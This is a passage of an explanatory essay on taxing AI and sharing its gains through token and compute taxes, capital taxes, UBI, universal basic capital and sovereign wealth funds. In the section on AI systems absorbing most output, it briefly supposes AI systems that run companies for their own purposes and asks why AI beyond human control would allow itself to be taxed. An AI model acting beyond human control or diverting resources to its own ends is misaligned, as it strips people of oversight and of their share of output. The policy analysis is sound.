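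The low figures mostly apply to investments that only just cover their costs. These are taxed little because the company can deduct the cost up front, and Korinek and Lockwood would spare this normal return anyway. The high figures mostly apply to existing assets and unusually high profits, which Dynan and colleagues estimate are taxed at about 28 percent in total. Shareholders in very profitable companies can still put off tax on their gains until they sell, and their heirs may never owe tax on gains made before the owner's death. Closing this inheritance loophole and raising the corporate rate would therefore tax more of AI's gains without a new tax on AI.

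### Taxes on AI itself

*34 Ways to Tax AI* (Ramzanali, 2026) lists options from fees on the water data centers use to taxes on robotaxis. Korinek and Lockwood sort the best-known proposals by whether they would tax consumption or the capital used in production.

| Tax | What it falls on | Where it fits |
|---|---|---|
| Token tax (on the text, images or other output that AI generates) | Consumption, if businesses are exempt | First stage |
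| Robot-service tax (for example, on robotic house cleaning) | Consumption | First stage |
| Digital services tax (for example, on AI subscriptions) | Consumption | First stage |
| Compute tax (on owning AI hardware or computing capacity) | Capital | Mainly second stage |
| Robot tax (on owning or operating robots) | Capital | Mainly second stage |

Korinek and Lockwood compare a compute tax to "taxing steel during the industrial revolution". A compute tax would make data centers less profitable to build and so slow the growth that is supposed to pay for everyone's income.

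They would exempt businesses from a token tax for a related reason. If a law firm pays tax on the AI it uses, it charges its clients more, and a client that makes furniture then raises its own prices. The tax included in the price of a chair then depends on how many of the firms involved used AI, and each firm has a reason to choose a worse method that avoids the tax. But the exemption would turn the token tax into an ordinary sales tax on consumer AI services, as Albrecht (2026) points out in *A compute tax is a REALLY dumb idea*. It would raise little money unless households came to spend much of their budget on AI directly.

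Greg Casar, a Democratic congressman from Texas, has proposed a tax on AI tokens to pay for housing construction, infrastructure, child care and elder care (Osmonbekov, 2026, *A new bill would tax AI tokens to fund jobs*). A co-sponsor says it would tax certain uses of AI, "especially when they lead to job cuts" (Thomson Reuters, *Experts Unpack Proliferating AI Tax Proposals*). Such a tax is meant to change what employers do as well as raise money.

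### A brake on automation

Simon Johnson, a Nobel laureate in economics at MIT, has called a compute tax a "sensible policy lever" for slowing automation. Korinek and Lockwood leave this purpose out of their formal model, but they discuss work by Korinek and Stiglitz that supports a version of it. When moving money from winners to losers is costly, a government may do better by taxing technology that replaces workers, so that inventors concentrate on tools that make workers more productive. This raises wages, so less redistribution is needed. Such a tax could help only early on, because it stops working once labor has lost most of its value.

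In *The AI Layoff Trap*, Hemenway Falk and Tsoukalas (2026) argue that employers automate more than is good even for employers. Suppose a job pays $100 and AI can do it for $30, so automating it saves the employer $70. If the laid-off worker recovers 30 percent of the lost pay through new work or benefits, and workers spend half their income on the industry's products, each layoff costs the industry $35 in sales. In an industry with many firms, almost all of that loss falls on the employer's competitors.

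Each further job is harder to automate than the last. A firm acting alone keeps automating jobs until the difficulty of the next one costs it the full $70. Firms acting together would stop at $35, so on these numbers firms acting alone automate twice as many jobs as would maximize their combined profits. A tax of about $35 on each automated job would correct this, but a tax on profits would not, because it takes the same fraction of profit however many jobs the firm automates.

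This is a real argument for slowing automation, but it holds only if the lost sales are not made up elsewhere. In the model, the loss shrinks as laid-off workers recover more of their pay, and disappears if they recover all of it. The argument also supports a tax on replacing workers rather than a tax on compute, which would fall just as heavily on a chip that searches for new drugs as on one that replaces call center workers.

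*Workers' Incentives and the Optimal Taxation of AI* (2026) finds that taxing AI becomes worthwhile when cognitive workers start to consider switching to manual jobs. They would have good reason to consider it in the Anthropic Institute's extreme scenario.

Albrecht thinks a compute tax would fail in practice. Lawmakers would have to decide whether a chip that renders a video game counts, and companies could train their models in Canada or the Gulf states instead. ITIF's *Taxing AI Compute Would Be a Mistake* (2026) adds that higher costs would hold back small firms most. Korinek himself has said that a compute tax would raise little money, and Michel notes that even a 100 percent tax on a projected $1.4 trillion of AI spending would not cover the federal deficit.

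A tax meant to slow automation does not need to raise much revenue, but governments should not also promise voters that it will be a large new source of income. Gordon and Patel explain in *AI Tax Debate Misses The Threat That's Already Here* that the more a tax discourages AI, the less there is to tax. A more serious problem is that computing can move. An American employer can replace its staff with AI that runs on servers in Canada, so a US tax on hardware could drive away data centers without saving the jobs. A tax on business use of AI would apply wherever the servers were. This makes it the better option if Congress wants to slow automation, although it would still make useful AI more expensive.

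### When AI systems absorb most output

In the second stage, an AI system might run a company by itself and spend nearly all the company's earnings on more data centers and power plants. The company would pay few wages and report little profit, and little of its output would reach human consumers. A few very rich owners who reinvested almost everything would create a similar problem. Korinek and Lockwood conclude that governments would then have to tax capital directly, including its normal return.

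In their model, an AI system owns all the capital. It uses part of its resources for its own purposes, which the government cannot tax, and reinvests the rest. The government takes a fraction τ of what would have been reinvested, and people live on that. Taking more allows people to consume more this year but leaves less capital to grow, as when a forester decides how much timber to cut. Let β be the discount factor, which is how much people value consumption next year relative to consumption now. The best tax is

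τ = 1 − β

If β is 0.96, the tax is 4 percent a year. More patient people should choose a lower tax and let the capital grow. The AI system's productivity makes no difference in this version because two effects cancel out. Faster growth makes waiting more rewarding, but it also makes people richer later, so they have less need to wait.

The 4 percent tax applies to the capital stock plus the year's output, minus what the AI system spends on its own purposes, rather than to profit. If $100 trillion of capital grows to $120 trillion in a year after that spending, the tax takes $4.8 trillion, or 24 percent of the gain. If the capital grew by only 4 percent, the tax would take slightly more than the whole gain.

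The best rate is about 11 percent if capital again grows by 20 percent a year before tax but people care more about keeping their consumption steady, and so want to spend some of their future wealth early. In the $100 trillion example, the tax would then take almost $13 trillion, or nearly two thirds of the gain. Today's corporate tax could be a starting point, but governments would have to remove its deductions for depreciation and interest, which exist largely to exempt the normal return.

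The model has only one economy, so the AI system cannot move its capital to a country with lower taxes. The model also gives no weight to the AI system's welfare.

In *Discussion of Anton Korinek and Lee Lockwood*, the Harvard Business School economist Weinzierl (2025) argues that taxing capital is less radical than they suggest. Most countries already tax dividends, interest, capital gains and corporate profits, whatever the theory recommends. He thinks they do so partly because such taxes help people accept the political and economic system as legitimate. Standard models leave out this benefit, which could outweigh the investment lost to a capital tax, especially if AI has made goods abundant. The benefit also weakens the case against capital taxes in the first stage, when a few owners may be growing very rich while most people lose their wages.

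His other objection is harder to answer. He asks why AI systems beyond human control would "allow" people to tax them. Korinek and Lockwood assume that the government can collect, so their formula applies to AI systems that manage their own affairs but still obey tax law. If people stay in charge, a government or nonprofit that ran such a system for everyone's benefit could also use the formula, paying out the same fraction, 1 − β, of its resources each year and reinvesting the rest.

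## Should people be given cash, services, paid work or ownership?

Once governments have raised the money, they could pay people cash, provide free services, subsidize jobs or give people assets to own. Trammell and Ho (2026), in *Controlling the capital after AGI*, put the main proposals in order by how much control each gives people over the capital that would then produce most income. (Trammell, who wrote with Patel on wealth inequality, and Anson Ho both work at the research organization Epoch AI.)

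Universal basic income (UBI) gives people the least control over capital. A sovereign wealth fund, which is a state-owned investment fund, gives them more. Universal basic capital (UBC), under which each person owns shares or other income-producing assets, gives them more still. Universal basic services, such as free housing and food, give people about as little control as UBI, because they change what people receive but not who owns the capital.

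| Proposal | What people receive | Who votes the shares | If a company moves abroad |
|---|---|---|---|
| Universal basic services | Free housing, food, health care and so on | Private owners | The government may lose the tax that pays for the services |
| UBI | Regular cash | Private owners | The government may lose the tax that pays for the cash |
| Sovereign wealth fund | Cash or services, paid for from the fund's returns | The state | The fund keeps its shares and dividends |
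| UBC | Dividends from their own shares | Each citizen, if the shares carry votes | Citizens keep their shares and dividends |

The last column assumes that the company's new home country respects foreign shareholders. Even if it does, it could tax the dividends before they leave the country. The ordering is also only approximate, because a fund that votes half of a company's stock can change what the company does, while millions of people with a few shares each may never act together. Trammell and Ho accept that an active, democratically run fund could in some ways give citizens more say than UBC.

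### Cash

OpenResearch, a nonprofit that Sam Altman of OpenAI helped fund, ran one of the largest American trials of unconditional cash. It chose 1,000 people at random to receive $1,000 a month for three years, starting in late 2020, while a control group of 2,000 received $50 a month. Everyone in the trial was between 21 and 40, had a low income and lived in Texas or Illinois.

Eva Vivalt and colleagues found that the larger payment made people 2 percentage points less likely to work and reduced their working time by about 1.3 hours a week. Excluding the payment, their income ended about $1,500 a year below the control group's, or roughly 13 cents less for each additional dollar they received. Most of the freed time went to leisure. Recipients did not move into better jobs. Their savings grew, but so did their debts, and their net worth hardly changed. Stress fell and mental health improved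 in the first year, but both effects had faded by the second.

*Redistributive Policies for the Times of Transformative AI* (Growiec, Prettner and Szkróbka, 2026) reports that such trials typically find a modest drop in work, and that no country has adopted a permanent UBI. These results are weak evidence about life after wages collapse. Recipients knew that the money would stop after three years, so giving up a good job was risky. More people might quit if the payments were permanent. But if machines can do the same work for a few dollars an hour, the economy loses little when someone quits, and the usual objection to UBI, that it discourages work, becomes much weaker.

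The trial was also too small to affect prices. If everyone in a city received $1,000 a month and nobody built more housing, landlords could collect some of the money as higher rent. The recipients also used the money to top up their wages. As a single adult's only income, $12,000 a year is below the official US poverty line.

The rule for raising the payment could matter as much as the starting amount. Suppose a UBI starts at 20 percent of GDP and stays fixed in dollars. After n years of GDP growth at rate g, it is worth 20/(1 + g)^n percent of GDP, or 7.7 percent after ten years of 10 percent growth. Linking the payment to consumer prices would protect what it buys on average, but if the 10 percent growth is on top of inflation, the payment would still fall to 7.7 percent of GDP. Recipients would then bid for land and other scarce things against people whose incomes had grown much faster.

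Growiec and colleagues suggest linking the payment to total output or to capital instead. A UBI set at a quarter of capital income would equal 10 percent of GDP when capital's share of income is 40 percent, and 20 percent when it is 80 percent. The payment would therefore grow as people lost wage income.

Economists at Google DeepMind have also ranked policies, and they favor a negative income tax. Under such a tax, a person with no income might receive $12,000 a year and lose 50 cents of that for each dollar earned, so the payment would reach zero at an income of $24,000. A UBI of $12,000 combined with a 50 percent tax on everyone's first $24,000 of income would leave each person with the same amount of money, but more money would pass through the government. Sending $12,000 to each of about 340 million Americans would cost about $4.1 trillion a year before taxes recovered any of it.

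The saving from a negative income tax is largest while most people still earn a good income. As wages fall, more people qualify for the full amount, and the negative income tax turns into a UBI. The tax office would also have to decide what counts as income. Someone whose shares double in value but who sells none of them might report no income and collect the full payment.

### Sharing the income or sharing the ownership

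Growiec and colleagues compare UBI, UBC and several taxes in a single framework. They write output as

Y = F(K, G(H, AI))

where K is physical capital, including chips and robots, H is human cognitive work and AI is software. Every machine needs instructions, which can come from a person or from software. The economists assume that software improves faster than people do, that investors keep adding capital, and that each input earns roughly what it contributes. They also assume that, without any new policy, each kind of income stays as unequally spread as it is now.

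As in the earlier models, human work stays scarce only while some essential tasks still need people. Once software can do all of those tasks, it isn't scarce either, because a company can copy it onto any suitable chip. Hardware is scarce, so its share of income approaches 100 percent, while the shares going to people and software approach zero. A tax on software would therefore eventually raise almost no revenue.

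| Policy | Effect on inequality in the short run | Effect once AI can do all essential work |
|---|---|---|
| UBI | Depends on who pays for it | Depends on who pays for it |
| Token tax that pays for a UBI | Lowers it, possibly by more than a capital tax | Close to none |
| Capital tax that pays for a UBI | Lowers inequality of income but not of ownership | The same, if the UBI keeps pace with capital income |
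| UBC | Lowers inequality of both income and ownership | The same, and payments keep pace by themselves |

Before counting who pays for it, a UBI leaves the gap in dollars between any two people unchanged, so it is neutral by that measure, but it reduces inequality measured as a ratio. If two people have $10,000 and $90,000 and each receives $10,000 more, the gap is still $80,000, but the richer person now has 5 times as much as the poorer one instead of 9 times.

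The result for the token tax depends on treating software separately from hardware. A real tax on AI output would apply to the whole price of the service, which includes the cost of the chips, so it could keep raising money long after the software had become almost free. A company with no serious competitor could also keep charging a high price for its software, even if copying it cost very little. The case against relying on a token tax is therefore weaker than it appears in the table, but the case for taxing or owning hardware still holds.

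In theory, a capital tax and UBC can produce the same incomes. If the government taxes capital income at 40 percent and shares out the revenue equally, people get the same money as if they jointly owned 40 percent of the capital. Growiec and colleagues expect the two to differ in practice, though they call this prediction speculative. Under the tax, owners can hide profits or move them abroad, and they have a reason to lobby for a UBI that grows more slowly than their own income. The framework also leaves out how savers would respond, so it can't be used to weigh the lower inequality against any loss of investment.

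*Plan A*, from the forecasting group AI Futures Project, proposes that countries cap the total number of robots and the amount of computing power, auction permits to build them, and pay out the proceeds as a "Citizen's Dividend". This would work much like a capital tax that funds a UBI, but companies would find it harder to evade because they would have to pay before building anything.

### Paid work

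Weinzierl, who defends capital taxes, also makes a case for subsidizing work. A job can provide a routine, colleagues and a sense of being useful, and a subsidy could keep people in jobs that employers would otherwise automate.

The cost of a wage subsidy depends on how far wages have fallen. The bookkeeper in the earlier example does work worth $3 an hour. Raising the pay to $20 takes a subsidy of $17 an hour, or $34,000 for a year of 2,000 hours, in return for $6,000 worth of bookkeeping. A subsidy that large is mostly a basic income with a work requirement.

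In *Preparing for the (Non-Existent?) Future of Work* (2022), Korinek and Maria Juelfs ask how a planner who wanted the greatest total well-being would divide work and income as machines improved. The planner would phase out work gradually, beginning with people who produce little and dislike their jobs, since they gain the most from free time. Many existing welfare systems instead press low earners to work.

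Their argument allows for people who enjoy working. Someone who values the company and routine of a job can keep one at $3 an hour, or volunteer, while living on a transfer. A government has reason to encourage work only where it brings benefits that people do not weigh for themselves. Some of these benefits go to other people, for example if a town where people work has stronger friendships and less unrest. Some go to the worker, who may quit without foreseeing how lonely life at home will be.

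That seems the better rule, but nobody knows how large those benefits would be. Unemployed people today tend to be unhappier than their loss of income alone would explain. Part of that harm may come from being out of work in a society where most adults have jobs, and that part would fade if not working became normal. A government could also support clubs, classes or volunteering directly, without paying people to do what a machine does for less.

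Wage insurance fits an earlier stage, when people who lose well-paid jobs can still find work that pays less. It covers part of the difference between the old and new wages for a limited time. A US program for workers aged 50 and over who had lost jobs to imports paid half of the difference, up to $10,000 over two years. Without that cap, a worker whose annual pay fell from $80,000 to $50,000 would receive $15,000 a year. The payment encourages people to take a new job quickly, because they receive it only if they work.

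Wage insurance does nothing for people who cannot find any job, or for young people who never had a good wage to insure. If all wages keep falling, the payments also end while recipients are still getting poorer. Anthropic's *Policy on the AI Exponential* similarly argues that if AI caused unprecedented unemployment, governments would have to move from temporary support to permanently replacing income for much of the workforce. The company mentions basic income, sovereign wealth funds and shared equity as possible forms, but says it is less certain about the right answers in that case.

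### Ownership

People with a UBI could buy shares themselves, so Trammell and Ho ask why the state should do it for them. Some people might save too little because they are used to being able to go back to work. In the OpenResearch trial, three years of payments added almost nothing to recipients' net worth, which gives this some support, although the recipients were young and poor and had many other uses for the money. Spreading ownership might also prevent a few extremely rich people from having too much political power. And a large fund can invest in private companies that are closed to small savers.

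If people could sell the shares the state gave them, ownership would become concentrated again. Growiec and colleagues therefore say that UBC holdings should not be transferable. That protects people who would sell too cheaply, but it stops others from selling to pay for an operation or start a business.

The largest public stake proposed in the United States comes from Senator Bernie Sanders of Vermont, who introduced the *American A.I. Sovereign Wealth Fund Act* (2026) on June 18. It would impose a one-time 50 percent tax on the stock of the biggest AI companies, payable in shares. His office says in *Sanders Introduces Legislation to Create $7 Trillion AI Sovereign Wealth Fund* that the fund would be worth about $7 trillion and could begin by paying out 5 percent a year, or just over $1,000 a person. Seven commissioners, nominated by the president from a list provided by Congress and confirmed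 by the Senate, would vote the shares and could block company decisions. A summary of the act gives them five goals, including worker welfare, public safety and financial solvency.

The tax would apply to AI companies with more than $200 million in annual sales (Roll Call, *Sovereign wealth fund tax on AI companies unveiled by Sanders*, 2026). Companies with other lines of business would have to separate them from their AI work, and the bill contains rules against moving offshore to avoid the tax.

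The fund could not sell its shares. Sanders told reporters that the payments would come from the companies' dividends, but acknowledged that many AI companies are not yet profitable. If the companies paid dividends of 1 percent of their value, the fund would receive $70 billion a year, or about $200 a person. The commissioners could vote for larger dividends, but the companies would then have less money for new data centers.

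Even $1,000 a year would only supplement other income. Paying everyone $12,000 a year, the amount in the OpenResearch study, would take a fund of about $80 trillion if it paid out 5 percent a year. The fund could reach that size only if AI companies became more than ten times as valuable. That is possible if AI takes over most work, and the payment would then grow roughly when people needed it most.

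According to the legislation tracker BillTrack50 (2026), the bill has a single sponsor, and its last action was its referral to the Senate Finance Committee on the day Sanders introduced it. Roll Call described it as unlikely to pass a Republican Congress. If it does not pass before the current Congress ends in early January 2027, Sanders would have to reintroduce it.

President Trump has also spoken of giving the public a stake in AI companies. Fortune (2026) describes a voluntary version, linked to OpenAI's proposal for a "Public Wealth Fund", in which companies would donate shares. Industry sources expect companies to donate between 1 and 5 percent. At the valuations Sanders uses, paying out 5 percent of the donated shares' value each year would give each person between $20 and $100 annually.

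On October 18, 2026, Anthropic announced a plan to put 5 percent of its shares into an Anthropic Public Benefit Fund, subject to stockholder approval (*Investing in the public benefit*, 2026). The board could add another 2 percent for every 50 percent rise in the company's value above a set baseline. If those rises compound and the board approves every addition, the fund's stake would reach 13 percent once the company was worth slightly more than five times the baseline. The fund might give to nonprofits or directly pay particular groups, such as workers displaced by AI.

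Three days later, stockholders had not yet approved the plan, and Anthropic had not said who would oversee the fund or who would receive support, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Leaves Governance Open in 5% Share Fund Plan Ahead of IPO* (2026). The company has since sold shares to the public. Its seven founders hold 50.1 percent of the general shareholder vote, and a separate trust elects four of the seven directors (Zinner, *Anthropic After the IPO*, 2026).

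Because Anthropic would wholly own the fund, nobody outside the company would have a right to a payment or a vote on how to spend the money. In Trammell and Ho's ordering, the fund therefore counts as philanthropy, which gives people less control than a UBI does. It could still do a great deal of good, but households could not rely on it for income.

Individual accounts would give people a firmer claim. Windfall Trust's *Brief #14* discusses universal capital accounts, which resemble the US government's Trump Accounts for children but would also cover workers whose jobs are exposed to AI. The accounts would hold some AI shares, and people could withdraw money while changing careers.

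### Would the payments last?

Many people worry that any promise of income would be fragile once labor lost its value. Workers won votes and welfare states partly because employers and governments needed their labor, and a strike could stop production. If robots did all the work, strikes would have no effect, and the rich might stop paying the promised income.

Trammell and Ho think this could be too fatalistic. Every developed country already supports many people whose work it does not need, especially the elderly but also disabled people. If one rich person cheats on their taxes, the other taxpayers in effect pay for the courts that make that person comply, and this arrangement could continue after the people receiving support had stopped working.

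The comparison with pensioners is reassuring about individuals, but less so about whole populations. Pensioners have children who work, and most workers expect to become pensioners, so today's recipients have powerful allies. After full automation, nearly everyone outside a small group of owners would depend on transfers at the same time. Oil states are a closer comparison, because their governments can fund themselves from an industry that needs few workers. Norway, which was a stable democracy before it found oil, saves the money for the public. In Equatorial Guinea, the ruling family grew rich while most people stayed poor. Political institutions can therefore preserve the public's share without relying much on labor's bargaining power, but the most successful states built those institutions while they still needed workers.

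A government can still cut payments that come from a sovereign wealth fund. Alaska pays residents a yearly dividend from a fund built on oil revenue, and in 2016 its governor cut the payment by about half during a budget crisis. The state owned the assets, but residents had no way to enforce the larger payment. The commissioners in Sanders's bill would likewise owe their jobs to whoever controlled the White House and the Senate.

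Shares in people's own names are harder to take away quietly, because a government that wanted to cancel them would have to weaken the same property law that protects the rich. But ownership also depends on politics. Sanders's bill would use an ordinary act of Congress to take half the stock of the largest AI companies from its current owners. Companies can also withhold dividends, or issue new shares to insiders until everyone else's stake is worth little.

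Trammell and Ho describe an extreme form of control, "kill switches" that would let each citizen shut down or even destroy some valuable equipment. Citizens could then withhold capital much as workers now withhold labor. They accept that this could be extremely dangerous if done badly, since the equipment might include a power grid, and they offer it mainly to show that legal title is not the strongest form of control. They also expect the range of politically possible options to start shrinking at some point. That favors handing out shares while most people still have jobs and can strike.
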